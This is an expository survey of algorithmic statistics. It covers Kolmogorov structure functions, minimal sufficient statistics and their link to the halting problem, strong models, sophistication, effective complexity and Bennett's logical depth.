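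One possible structure function belongs to a million-bit string with complexity 500,000. For every limit on model complexity below 500,000 bits, the string's shortest two-part code is about a million bits long, and at 500,000 it drops to half that length. The simplest sufficient model therefore takes about 500,000 bits to describe, as many as the string itself. The string is compressible, but by this definition it contains no noise, so an abstraction has nothing to leave out.

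Kolmogorov called a string *(α, β)-stochastic* if it has a model of complexity at most α in which its randomness deficiency is at most β. Informally, a string is stochastic if this holds with α and β both about log n. If α + β exceeds n by a logarithmic margin, every string of length n qualifies, because one can cut the list of all such strings into 2^α blocks of 2^β strings each. Some strings don't qualify when α + β is less than n by a similar margin.

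People are unlikely to come across such strings. Vereshchagin and Shen show that any randomized algorithm produces an n-bit string that is not (α, α)-stochastic with probability at most 2^(−α), up to a polynomial factor in n. They know no better example of the most extreme shape than the string constructed in the existence proof. Leonid Levin proved a less precise version of the result about shapes but never published it, because he did not believe that such strings, which contain a lot of information about the halting problem, "could exist in the world".

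However, nobody can confirm that a particular string is stochastic, because that would require knowing its complexity. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that scientists might one day find regularities in coin-toss data that a fair coin now seems to explain perfectly.

### What an algorithm can find

An algorithm can approximate h_x(α) from above. It runs all programs of at most α bits in parallel and keeps the smallest set containing x that any halted program has listed. The estimate never increases and eventually reaches the true value, but no one can tell when it has. The same method works for λ_x(α).

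The best-fit curve β_x(α) can't be approximated from above or from below, because a search's estimate of it, the smallest deficiency found so far, can move in either direction at any time. The estimate may fall when the search finds a new set. It may rise when the search finds a shorter description of x given a set it already has, since this increases the deficiency of x in that set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the curve would be computable with an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that reveals which programs halt.

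This is a good reason to look for short codes instead of trying to measure fit directly. The total length of any two-part code is an upper bound on K(x) plus the randomness deficiency of x in the code's model. A search that selects models by their estimated deficiency has no such bound, and may return to a model it has already rejected. By the theorem about the two deficiencies, the search for short codes ends with a model whose fit is close to the best, although nobody can compute how good the fit is. Vereshchagin and Vitányi argue that this is enough, since "we want the best model rather than a number that measures its goodness".

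Separating structure from noise is harder than finding a good model, because it requires knowing where the structure function first meets the sufficiency line. No algorithm can find the minimal sufficient statistic for every string, even when given K(x). For a string of n bits, it can't always determine the statistic's complexity to within about n/(10 log n) bits, or about 5,000 bits when n is a million.

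### Distributions, functions and recoded data

Statisticians usually work with probability distributions, not finite sets, but Kolmogorov pointed out that the choice makes little difference here. Giving every member of a set equal probability turns the set into a distribution. Conversely, a distribution P yields the set of all strings that are at least about as probable as x. If P(x) is 2^(−m), this set has at most about 2^m members, and it can be described by adding the number m to the description of P, which takes about log n bits.

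If a coin lands on 1 a third of the time, the sequences at least as probable as the coin record are those with at most 333 ones. There are about twice as many of these as sequences with exactly 333 ones, so the data part grows by only about one bit.

A model can also be a total function, a program that gives an output for every input. The function has to be total for much the same reason that a program listing a set has to finish its list. The data part is the shortest input that produces x, and the matching set contains the outputs for all inputs of that length. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that all three kinds of model give the same curves up to logarithmic terms.

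A computable, reversible recoding that maps the set of all strings onto itself changes the structure function's curve by no more than about the length of the program that performs it. Writing a record backwards or swapping its zeros and ones therefore leaves its structure the same. Replacing x with its shortest program is not such a recoding, because most strings are not the shortest program for anything. That program is incompressible, so its curve follows the sufficiency line almost from the start, whatever the curve of x looked like. The original curve returns only if the models are restricted to sets of shortest programs.

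## Does the minimal model describe the data or the halting problem?

When a slightly more complex model makes the total code much shorter, all the best models of a string contain nearly the same information. That information is about which computer programs eventually halt, so two unrelated strings can have the same "structure". The agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that different observers would find the same structure. This is the most damaging objection from within the theory to the idea that a minimal sufficient statistic captures a concept.

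### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually halts or runs forever. If a program halts, running it long enough will show that, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem for every program. The i-th bit of the *halting sequence* is 1 if program number i halts and 0 if it doesn't.

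About m bits are enough to determine which of the 2^m possible m-bit programs halt. These bits give the number of programs that halt. Someone who knows this number can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and conclude that the others never will.

Vereshchagin and Shen work with a closely related quantity, Ω_m, the number of strings whose complexity is at most m. It has about m binary digits, and no description of it is much shorter. If there were a much shorter one, a program could use it to list all the strings of complexity at most m, stop when the list was complete, and print the first string not on the list. That string would then have a description shorter than m bits, so it should have been on the list.

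### One recipe for every string

The list also gives a model for any string x of complexity m. Suppose 13 strings have complexity at most m, and x is the tenth to appear when all the short programs run in parallel. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, we can cut the list, in order of appearance, into blocks of eight, four and one. The model of x is the block of four. To describe this block, we only need to know that at least twelve strings will appear, because we can then wait for twelve and take the last four. The first two digits of 1101, which is 13 in binary, contain exactly this information.

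A block of 2^j strings can be described by the leading digits of Ω_m, which take about m − j bits, and the position of x in the block takes another j bits. The total is about m, the complexity of x, so the block is a sufficient statistic up to logarithmic terms. But the construction uses x only to choose the block.

Vereshchagin and Shen call these blocks standard descriptions, and prove that no other kind of model does appreciably better. For any model A of x, there is a standard description that is no more complex than A and gives a total code no longer than A's, and a short program can compute it from A. If A is a minimal sufficient statistic and the curve falls steeply just before A, the standard description can't be much simpler than A, so the two must contain the same information. But a standard description of i bits contains the same information as Ω_i, whatever x is.

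Vereshchagin and Shen use the example of restoring old sound recordings. A digitised recording contains a performance distorted by dust and scratches. Its minimal sufficient statistic would ideally contain the performance and the general character of the noise, and leave each crackle to the data part. But if two recordings had minimal statistics of the same complexity, with a steep fall before each, restoration would extract the same information from both, which Vereshchagin and Shen say "looks like a failure."

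These results hold only up to logarithmic terms, which might hide a difference. Bauwens's *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2018) therefore examines the question up to a constant. It defines a string's depth as the number of bits of halting information needed to compute a running time long enough to find a shortest description of the string. Given the depth, a minimal sufficient statistic solves the halting problem for all programs with fewer bits than the depth.

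The minimal model can also contain noise. Bauwens constructs infinitely many strings whose minimal sufficient statistic is longer than their depth by a fixed fraction of the string's length, although the strings share no more information with the halting sequence than their depth. This happens because a model also encodes its own length. If the first i bits of halting information would make the right model, but no short program can compute i from the shortest description of x, then specifying i takes extra bits that do not help compress x. The first i bits of halting information therefore fall slightly short of being sufficient. A sufficient model must be longer, with a length that a short program can compute from the shortest description.

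Bauwens thinks the effect may not matter in practice. In one version of the result, the strings must be longer than 2^65,536 bits, even with optimistic constants. In the other, most of the statistic may still be halting information. He also proposes a *weak sufficient statistic*, whose definition takes the model's complexity as given, so that the length no longer counts. The minimal weak sufficient statistic contains only halting information, since it is equivalent, up to a constant, to an initial segment of the halting sequence. The same is true of the simplest probability distribution of which the string is a typical outcome.

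### Why such strings are rare

Most strings on the list are in its first one or two blocks, and their models take only about log m bits to describe. The later a string appears, the smaller its block and the more digits of Ω_m its model contains. A string therefore has a large minimal statistic only if it appears when the list is nearly complete.

Such a string x contains halting information, because anyone who has x can generate the list until x appears and learn roughly how long the complete list is. Gács and colleagues show that if the position of x and the length of the list have the same first r binary digits, then x shares at least about r − 2 log r bits of information with the halting sequence. They call these strings "exotic".

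The previous section's bound on how often randomized algorithms produce such strings follows from a general fact about information, which Vereshchagin and Shen trace to Leonid Levin. If a string x shares d bits of information with a fixed string u, a random program is about 2^d times as likely to output x when it is given u as input as when it isn't. The probabilities with u add up to at most 1 over all strings, so the probabilities without u add up to at most about 2^(−d) over the strings that share d bits with u. If u is Ω_n and d is 100, the chance of producing such a string is at most about one in 10^30.

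If a string has a simple good model, a short program that halts on every input turns it into another string with a simple good model. A program that doesn't always halt can turn it into an exotic string, which has no such model. For example, the shortest description of an exotic string has a simple model, but running it prints the exotic string.

### Does the theory apply to physical data?

*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) concludes that algorithmic statistics "does not study strings in the physical world". The argument relies on Levin's Independence Postulate. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate another in the physical world, the postulate limits the information they share to about n + k bits. The halting sequence has a short definition, so any string that is easy to find should share very little information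 with it. By the theorem of Gács and colleagues, such a string has a flat structure function, meaning that even very simple models give a total code about as short as possible.

Epstein adds an argument based on Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must rule something out. Markov chains can fail as models, because some sequences pass every frequency test, so no Markov chain compresses them, although a short program prints them. The class of all finite sets never fails in this way on ordinary strings, since it always contains a simple set that gives a nearly optimal code. He therefore considers the class useless for finding out what structure a string has.

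The postulate is open to dispute, and Epstein notes that it conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which measuring a million electrons would create a world where the results encode a long stretch of halting information. But his argument hardly needs so strong a premise, because Levin's bound makes exotic strings extremely improbable if a short program with a source of random bits can simulate the process that produced the data.

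The coin record with 333 ones almost certainly appears early in the list of strings of complexity at most 923. The first block of that list is therefore another sufficient model for the record, and it takes about as many bits to describe as the count of ones. The same block would work equally well for almost any other string of that complexity, whether or not it came from a coin. Because the theory holds only up to a logarithmic error, it gives no reason to prefer the count. Gács and colleagues made a similar complaint about the looser version of the theory, in which a program can list a set without indicating when it has finished. In that version, a string's complexity alone determines its minimal statistic, so the first n digits of π have the same minimal statistic as many strings of only about log n digits.

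So Epstein is right about the minimal statistic of a single finite string, but it doesn't follow that two-part codes reveal nothing about physical data. Milovanov's *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) considers a source that emits bits one at a time with computable probabilities. After each bit, his method finds the distribution Q that minimises 3K(Q) − log Q(x), where x is the string of bits so far, and uses Q to predict the next bit. This quantity is a two-part code length with the model part counted three times. He proves that the predictions converge to the true probabilities on every sequence that is random with respect to the source.

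The method works because the description of the true source, P, stays the same length while the data grow. Distributions much more complex than P can never give the shortest total description, so only finitely many candidates remain. If the sequence is not random with respect to one of these candidates, the code based on that candidate eventually becomes longer than the code based on P. Under this rule, a block that suits only records of one complexity would have to change as the record grew, and its description would eventually be too long.

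But the guarantee is weak for short records. Milovanov's bound on the total squared error is proportional to K(P) · 2^(1.5 K(P)), which is about 20 billion for a source that takes 20 bits to describe. Ray Solomonoff's older method, which averages over all possible explanations, has a bound proportional to K(P), which is 20 here, although the method can fail on some random sequences. Milovanov doesn't know whether his bound has to be so large. His theorem also covers only predictions, and two distributions could make nearly the same predictions while describing the source quite differently.

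### Restricting the models

Epstein proposes substantially limiting the permitted models and the ways of encoding them. Vereshchagin and Shen study classes of sets that an algorithm can list, that contain the set of all strings of each length, and in which a modest number of smaller sets can cover any larger one. In such a class, short two-part codes still correspond to a good fit, although this is harder to prove than for unrestricted sets.

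The sets of sequences with a fixed number of ones don't qualify, because no two of them overlap, so small ones can't cover a large one. *Hamming balls*, each of which contains all the strings that differ from a given centre in at most r places, do qualify. They suit messages that have passed through an unreliable channel. Finding a simple ball that contains x amounts to finding a simple string close to x. The model part then identifies a cleaned-up version of the data, which is much closer to what one wants when restoring a recording.

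Restricting models to Hamming balls also changes which strings have structure. Vereshchagin and Shen take a set E of strings of length n, spread so evenly that no ball of a certain radius contains more than n of them. An exhaustive search can find such a set, so E is simple. If x is a random member of E, then E is an excellent model of x. But a ball of that radius around x contains so few members of E that describing the ball takes nearly as many bits as describing x, and specifying the position of x within the ball takes many more bits. So no Hamming ball is a simple good model of x.

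Vereshchagin and Shen prove that restricted curves can take nearly any shape, with an error of order √(n log n), or about 4,500 bits for a million-bit string. Epstein objects that their proof uses halting information to construct the string, so the string is again exotic. In this example, however, a random member of E is not exotic, since it is chosen at random from a simple set. Restricted models can therefore distinguish between ordinary strings, which unrestricted models hardly can. But someone has to choose the model class, as in practical MDL.

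### Strong models

Vereshchagin's alternative keeps every finite set as a candidate but considers how the model is computed from the data. A short program can compute the standard description of x from x by enumerating the list until x appears and its block is full, but it would never halt on a string too complex to be on the list. The *total conditional complexity* of A given x, written CT(A|x), is the length of the shortest program that turns x into A and halts on every input. A *strong model* of x is a model A for which CT(A|x) is small.

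A set is a strong model, up to small changes, exactly when it belongs to a simple partition, which is a rule that sorts strings into classes that don't overlap. For example, a rule could sort strings by their number of ones. Strong models are closer to the ordinary idea of a concept, which should apply to more than the thing that prompted it.

A theorem by Milovanov shows that the requirement can exclude halting information. One example is a string of a million bits whose first half has complexity 250,000 and no simple good model, and whose second half is random. The natural model is the set of all million-bit strings with the same first half, which takes 250,000 bits to describe and leaves 500,000 for the data part. This model is strong, but no standard description with roughly the same two lengths is, because its total conditional complexity is at least a fixed fraction of 250,000 bits.

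Strong models also recover a property of Fisher's minimal statistics. If A is a strong minimal sufficient statistic, then a short program that always halts can compute A from any other sufficient statistic. Someone who has removed only part of the noise can therefore remove the rest without going back to the data.

Vereshchagin and Shen call a string *normal* if it has strong models as good as its other models, and *strange* if it doesn't. Normal strings exist for every possible shape of the structure function, again with an error of order √(n log n). One strange string has 900,000 bits and a complexity of 600,000. It has a sufficient model that takes 300,000 bits to describe and leaves 300,000 for the data part. But no strong model gives a code much shorter than 900,000 bits until its own description takes about 600,000, as many as the string's complexity. This holds even when CT(A|x) is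 allowed to be as large as 300,000. Random sampling can produce strange strings with high probability, but only from a set that is itself very complex. Strange strings are also exotic, so they are unlikely to matter for work with real data.

For ordinary data, too many models are strong. If a set takes only about ten bits to describe, a short program can ignore its input and print the set, and this program halts on every input. For the coin record, both the count and the first block of the list are therefore strong, but they differ in how long they take to apply. Counting the ones in a new record is quick, whereas checking whether the record belongs to the block could mean running programs until about 2^913 strings have appeared.

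## How much structure does a single object contain?

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans use television in *The problem of Sophistication* to explain why K(x) is a poor measure of how interesting an object is. White noise has the highest possible complexity and a simple repeating pattern has a very low one, but viewers prefer broadcasts with faces, dialogue and plot twists, which fall somewhere in between. *Sophistication* is meant to measure only the structure in an object. It is the length of the model part in a near-shortest two-part description, so it reduces the minimal sufficient statistic to one number for each string.

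### Koppel's definition

Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication in 1987 and 1988 for infinite sequences. His models were programs whose output only grows as they read more input. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi later simplified the definition for finite strings, as did Antunes and Fortnow (2009), in *Sophistication Revisited*. In their version the model is a *total* program, one that halts on every input. The sophistication of x at *significance level* c is

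soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p is total, p prints x when given some input d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

The program p is the model part and d is the data part. The number c is how many bits longer the two-part code may be than the shortest description. A larger c admits more programs, so sophistication never increases as c grows. Sophistication can't be much greater than K(x), because there is a total program of about that length that ignores its input and prints x.

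The finite-set version replaces p with a set S that contains x and minimises K(S), subject to K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + c. The minimum is the smallest complexity at which the structure function comes within c bits of the sufficiency line. Mota, Aaronson and colleagues study a looser variant in *Sophistication as Randomness Deficiency*, which requires only that the randomness deficiency of x in S is at most c. In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) explain that all these versions agree up to differences of order log n in both the value and the allowance c.

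As with sets, a string of 1,000 zeros and a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses both score near 0. The model for the zeros is a short program that prints as many zeros as its input specifies, and the model for the tosses is the program that copies its input to its output.

The coin record with 333 ones also scores near 0, although the count of ones took up 10 bits of structure when the models were sets. A total program can read a count and a position from its input and print the corresponding sequence. The input still takes 923 bits, but the count is now in the data part. A set can't do this because every member's position takes the same number of bits, whereas the inputs to a program can have different lengths. The discrepancy is only about log n, which is consistent with the equivalence of the two versions, but it shows how a model that covers many simpler models as special cases can shift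 their details into the data part.

### Why the model must halt on every input

If any program could be a model, this shift would leave the model with no information about the object. Suppose program p prints x when given d. The universal computer U can run any program, so it prints x when given p and d. We can therefore take U as the model and treat both p and d as data. The total length grows only by the length of U's description, which is the same for every x. Vitányi concludes that every string would then have a sophistication of 0, up to a constant, which would make the measure worthless.

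Requiring totality excludes U, because U doesn't halt when it runs a program that never halts. No total program can run every total program either. If a total program V could, we could write another program that takes a number i, uses V to run total program number i on input i, and adds 1 to the result. This new program would also be total, but for every i its output on input i would differ from that of program number i, so V could not run it.

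Sets, distributions and total programs all give nearly the same structure function, so the amount of structure doesn't shrink gradually as the model class widens. Vitányi points out that it falls to nothing abruptly when the class includes a universal model. He takes this as evidence that the separation of structure from noise is not an artefact of the model class.

Totality also explains why no algorithm can find the best model for every string. Given x and a total program f with the shortest two-part code for x, we could run f on every input, shortest first, until x appeared. The length of that input plus the length of f would equal K(x), up to a constant.

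### Strings that are all structure

Vitányi proves that for every length n, some string has a sophistication greater than n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For a million-bit string, this bound is within about 30 bits of the full length, ignoring the constant. Such a string is almost incompressible, like a record of fair coin tosses, but almost none of its information is noise.

Nobody can point to one, though, because of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. For any formal system of proof, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity above L. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found a proof that K(x) > L for some string x, and then print x. The program would need little more than the digits of L, so x would have a description far shorter than L bits. Sophistication can't exceed complexity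 by more than a constant, so the system also can't prove that a particular string's sophistication is much above L. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, L is often no more than a few thousand for typical machines.

Antunes and colleagues give the example of the part of the halting sequence that covers all programs shorter than n bits, which is easy to define but impossible to compute. Its complexity is only about n, the same as that of a random n-bit string, but they describe its structure as very complicated.

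Nature isn't an obvious source of objects with high sophistication. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* considers two fluids that form extremely intricate patterns as they mix. With unlimited computing power and suitable random initial data, a program could reproduce the process from the laws of fluid dynamics. Those laws are short, so the patterns add almost nothing to the sophistication.

### A small change in the allowance

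Vitányi's highly sophisticated strings are sophisticated only if c is small. Suppose x has a million bits and a sophistication within 30 bits of a million. Its complexity must then also be near a million, so the program that copies its input describes x in only a few dozen bits more than the shortest description. With a smaller allowance, x is nearly all structure. With an allowance of, say, 100 bits, the copying program qualifies and x is nearly all noise. (All of these figures ignore constants.)

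Antunes and colleagues prove that even a change in c that doesn't depend on the length of the string can have this effect. For some constant e and every large enough c, there are infinitely many strings x for which

soph_c(x) − soph_{c + e log c}(x) ≥ ¾ |x|

Increasing the allowance by a fixed number of bits lowers the sophistication by at least three-quarters of the string's length, however long the string is. With a slightly larger increase, the fraction can be as close to 1 as one likes. They conclude that the sophistication of a string is a function of the allowance c, not a single number. But that function contains much the same information as the structure function, which sophistication was meant to replace with one number.

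The position of the cut between the two parts can also carry information. For example, if a random 1,000-bit string ends in 1001000, which is 72 in binary, the model part can hold the first 72 bits and the data part the next 921. A receiver who sees 72 bits in the model part can work out the last seven bits, so they don't need to be sent. The trick saves seven bits on a string that no ordinary program can shorten, and puts 72 bits of noise in the model part. Antunes and colleagues show that this makes sophistication finite even for some negative values of c. The trick works only if programs don't have to mark where they end. Vitányi's programs do, so the position of the cut gives the receiver no extra information.

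### Coarse sophistication

Antunes and Fortnow suspected the instability before anyone had proved it, and proposed a measure that counts the allowance as a penalty. They called it *coarse sophistication*:

csoph(x) = min over c of [ soph_c(x) + c ]

For the million-bit string above, the copying program gives a model of almost no bits with a penalty of a few dozen bits, so the coarse sophistication is at most a few dozen. No string of length n can have a coarse sophistication much more than n/2, because the copying program gives at most about n − K(x), the program that ignores its input and prints x gives about K(x), and the smaller of the two is never more than n/2. *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (Adriaans, 2012) defines another measure with the same ceiling, which is 0 for random strings and at most about half the length of a compressible one, given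 certain assumptions about how the machines are numbered.

Coarse sophistication no longer depends on a choice of c, but it gives one bit of allowance the same weight as one bit of model, and nothing in the theory requires that. Antunes and colleagues acknowledge Nikolay Vereshchagin's objection that a slight change in this weight can have drastic effects. Suppose x has a million bits and a complexity of 500,000, and each bit added to the model shortens the total code by one bit until the model reaches 500,000 bits. The theorem about the shapes of structure functions guarantees that such a string exists, up to logarithmic terms. At equal weights, every allowance from 0 to 500,000 gives the same sum. The best model has 500,000 bits if a bit of allowance counts for 1.01 bits, and almost none if it counts for 0.99. The sum changes by only about 1%, so in this case coarse sophistication is stable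 as a number but doesn't determine which part of the string is structure.

Bauwens defines a variant called m-sophistication, which lies between coarse and ordinary sophistication, and proves that no algorithm can approximate m-sophistication or coarse sophistication from above or below, even if a very large error is allowed.

### Two problems for every version

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue that the difficulties go beyond the choice of c. The abstract of their *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) calls many existing proposals unsound and suggests that "it may be impossible to objectively quantify the sophistication." In the talk, they ask that any such measure have the qualities that make K(x) convincing. It should measure structure, have no upper limit, and change by at most a constant when the reference machine changes.

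Some proposals fail the last test badly because they measure a model by its number in the reference machine's list of machines. The talk describes a universal machine that selects machine number i when its input begins with 2^i zeros. This hardly affects K(x), because a program can begin by selecting a more efficient universal machine, which takes a fixed number of bits. But a model that would normally take 400 bits to describe would need more zeros on this machine than the observable universe could store. Measuring a model by the length of the shortest program that computes it, as Koppel's successors do, fixes this, but two problems remain.

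Sophistication can underfit, leaving structure in the data part of the description. Bloem and colleagues give the universal computer U a time limit set by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that no practical computation would come near the limit. The limited machine always stops, so it is total and can serve as a model. It does exactly what U does for any string whose shortest program finishes in time, so the universal-model collapse returns for all but the most exotic strings. Bloem and colleagues show that for some reference machines, the limited machine always determines the sophistication of ordinary strings. The dialogue and plot twists of a film then count as noise, and only information that would probably take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack counts as structure.

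The other is overfitting, where noise ends up in the model part. A reference machine can add a fixed penalty, say 1,000 bits, to every model except those that print a single string, and it remains universal because the penalty is constant. But if c is smaller than the penalty, only models that state the whole string qualify, so the sophistication of every string equals its complexity. If this happens on every machine, sophistication is the same as K(x). If it happens only on some, sophistication depends on the choice of machine. The sharp cut-off at c causes this, because a constant change in a model's length can move it into or out of the set of candidates.

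Treating sophistication as a function of c partly solves the second problem. Changing the reference machine changes the length of each model and of the shortest description by at most a constant, so the curve moves by at most a constant along each axis. The sophistication at a single value of c may still change a lot, but the curve depends on the machine no more than K(x) does.

This doesn't help with underfitting. Suppose the time-limited machine takes 500 bits to describe. An ordinary string then has sophistication at most 500 whenever c is at least 500, so the interesting part of the curve lies within a few hundred bits of the origin, where changing the universal machine can alter it completely. Vereshchagin's strong models don't exclude the time-limited machine either, because the set of everything it prints from inputs of a given length has a short description.

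Bloem and colleagues admit that their case that structure can never be separated unambiguously from noise is informal, and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. But the underfitting argument agrees with Epstein's result for sets, that ordinary strings have almost no structure when models can use unlimited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* limits models' running time, and so treats the amount of structure in an object as dependent on the observer's computing power.

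## What do effective complexity and logical depth measure?

Sophistication depends only on an object, a reference machine and an allowance. One of its two best-known rivals adds an investigator's judgment, and the other adds computing time. *Effective complexity*, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed, is also the description length of an object's regularities, but it lets an investigator decide that certain features count as regular. *Logical depth*, which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed, is the time a computer needs to produce the object from a near-shortest program.

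### Ensembles and total information

Gell-Mann and Lloyd model an object with an *ensemble*, a probability distribution over the objects that could have appeared in its place. According to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019), effective complexity is the length of the shortest description of the ensemble, and *total information* is that length plus the ensemble's entropy. Both numbers depend on the ensemble, so the definition needs a rule for choosing the ensemble.

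Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, make the rule precise. They imagine a scientist who has a single observation x and wants to guess the process that generated it. A good guess E should be simple, so K(E) should be small. It should also rule things out. A uniform distribution over a billion physical theories is easy to state but explains little, and its high entropy H(E) reflects how much it leaves open. The total information adds the two:

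Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

The observation should also be *typical* of E, meaning that its probability is not much lower than 2^(−H(E)), the probability of an ordinary outcome. The effective complexity of x is then

min { K(E) : E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)) and Σ(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

The numbers δ and Δ set the leeway. If x is typical of E, then Σ(E) is at least roughly the length of a two-part code for x, so Σ(E) can't be far below K(x).

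For the coin record with 333 ones, the fair coin takes almost no bits to describe but has an entropy of 1,000 bits, which is 77 more than the record's complexity. A coin that lands on 1 a third of the time takes a few bits to describe and has an entropy of 918 bits. If Δ is 20, the fair coin is excluded, and the record's effective complexity is a few bits.

Neither condition is enough alone. The same biased coin gives a record of 1,000 zeros a probability of 2^(−585), far higher than 2^(−918), so the record passes the typicality test. The coin fails as a model of that record only because its total information is hundreds of bits more than the length of a short program that prints the zeros in a loop. An ensemble that always produces one simple string has very little total information, but it gives every other string a probability of 0, so those strings fail the typicality test.

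Ay and colleagues prove that a random string of length n has effective complexity of at most about log n, and that for every n some string has effective complexity close to n. They also show that when δ is near 0, effective complexity equals the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic up to logarithmic terms, so in this form it is essentially the same as sophistication.

### The investigator's constraints

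Gell-Mann and Lloyd added the option of restricting the ensembles, and Ay and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. First, a scientist may judge a property important. Someone studying the present state of the universe might insist that a theory explain why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist will tend to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who regards the value as an accident. Second, a scientist may know something besides x. Someone who has measured the molecules of a gas usually knows its temperature too, and can reject ensembles that would give the gas a different temperature.

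Suppose 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give 507 ones. Without constraints, the fair coin is a good model and the record's effective complexity is near 0. If an investigator requires the model to predict 507 ones, the model has to include that number, which takes up to 10 bits. The entropy of the sequences with 507 ones is about 5.5 bits less than the fair coin's 1,000 bits, so the total information rises by less than 5 bits. The new model qualifies if Δ is at least as large as this increase.

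The investigator's choice of constraints can add only a limited amount to the effective complexity of a random string that satisfies them. Ay and colleagues show that this complexity is at most about log n plus the length of a program that checks the constraints. The result requires the constraints to meet some technical conditions and Δ to grow by the length of that program.

### McAllister's objection

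According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves call effective complexity subjective, because the observer decides what counts as a regular feature. The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that this makes it unsuitable as a measure of information content. A data set usually contains several patterns, each with its own level of noise. Hourly temperatures from a weather station, for example, can be described as a daily cycle with a lot of noise, as daily and seasonal cycles with less noise, or as a detailed history of passing storms with even less. Someone estimating heating bills and someone studying storms will draw the boundary between pattern and noise in different places, so the data have no single effective complexity.

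McAllister thinks effective complexity works no better for strings without a physical interpretation. Their effective complexity is close to zero, equal to K or arbitrary, depending on the extra criterion that picks out the regular part. He prefers K, which avoids the problem because it doesn't separate pattern from noise.

Gell-Mann and Lloyd's rule limits the investigator's choice of ensemble. One first minimises the total information and then takes the simplest ensemble that achieves the minimum. Ten years of hourly temperatures make 87,600 readings. If knowing the daily cycle saves half a bit per reading, it saves 43,800 bits in all, and the cycle itself takes perhaps a few hundred bits to describe. An ensemble that treats the daily cycle as noise is therefore far from the minimum, and the rule excludes it whatever the investigator wants to know.

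But the rule selects a minimal sufficient statistic. For ordinary data, that statistic is nearly empty when models can use unlimited time, so the rule leads to the "close to zero" case in McAllister's list. Antunes and colleagues mention that Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested limiting how long the program for the ensemble can run. A tight enough limit would exclude the all-purpose models that cause the problem, because finding a probability under one of them can require running all the short programs.

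Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, accept that the value is not unique, but argue that a suitably defined context could in principle determine it. Effective complexity would then give information about the context of an investigation as well as its object. The constraints of Ay and colleagues are one way to specify such a context. On this account the measure remains usable, but the data alone do not determine the right abstraction.

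Gell-Mann seems to have accepted that complexity depends on the choice of description. In a discussion after a lecture by Bennett, he said that for short messages one should specify the describing system, its language and the *coarse-graining* (the level of detail) from the beginning, and could define absolute quantities only after that, "if at all". In the same discussion, the physicist Wojciech Zurek argued that observers who can communicate easily will also agree on which coarse-grainings are simple. That would limit how far their measurements could diverge, but it would not settle which of several simple patterns they ought to care about.

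### Evidence of a long history

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett considers several candidates for the quantity that increases when matter organises itself, as when a lifeless planet acquires fish and plants. Free energy, the capacity to do work, fails because a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body. K fails because it is highest for sequences of coin tosses. Mutual information between distant parts of an object does better, since two cells from opposite ends of an animal share a genome, whereas opposite ends of a crystal share little more than its orientation. But smashing glass with a hammer produces a great deal of mutual information at once, because the broken surfaces match atom by atom.

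Bennett thinks complexity should only be able to grow slowly, a principle he calls the *slow growth law*. Bacteria took geological ages to arise, but a single one can quickly fill a bottle of nutrients with its descendants. A good measure of complexity should therefore increase a lot from no bacteria to one, but very little from one to a bottleful.

Charles Bennett proposes measuring the computation that an object's history must have involved. In a blog post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he starts from the idea that an object's shortest program is its most plausible explanation. If the shortest programs take a long time to produce the object, it is unlikely to have arisen quickly. An object can be old without being deep. A fossil is deep, but an old rock may be shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

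Semenov and colleagues quote two definitions that Bennett tried before his final one. The simpler one defines a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for a million-bit string has 999,990 bits and runs for a trillion years, while a program that contains the string verbatim has 1,000,020 bits and finishes almost immediately. The string's depth is a trillion years. A slight change to the string or to the universal machine could make the verbatim program the shorter one, which would reduce the depth to almost nothing.

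The other definition sets the depth of a string at *significance level* s to the shortest running time among programs that output it and are at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. In the example, the verbatim program is 30 bits longer, so the string is deep if s is 10 and shallow if s is 30. If the verbatim program were 1,000 bits longer, the string would be deep at every level below 1,000. Depth is therefore a function of s, just as sophistication is a function of its allowance.

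Bennett's preferred version considers all programs, not only the shortest. A string is *t-deep with b bits of confidence* if programs that finish within t steps account for less than a fraction 2^(−b) of the probability that a randomly generated program produces it. A quick origin is then less plausible than a fair coin landing tails b times in a row. Bennett includes the longer programs because a string might have no short fast program but so many longer fast ones that a quick origin is still likely, although nobody has proved that such strings exist.

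An all-zero string is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program for it is much shorter than the one that copies it out. Bennett suggests that the second million digits of π might be deep, but nobody has proved it. They can't be very deep, because known algorithms for π are fast.

Bennett constructs strings that are provably deep. For a suitable N, a short program can run every program for fewer than 2^N steps and print the first N-bit string that a randomly typed program has a probability below 2^(−N/2) of producing in that time. Such a string exists because the probabilities of all the N-bit strings can't add up to more than 1. The short program has a fair chance of being typed at random, but almost none of the string's probability comes from programs that finish in fewer than 2^N steps.

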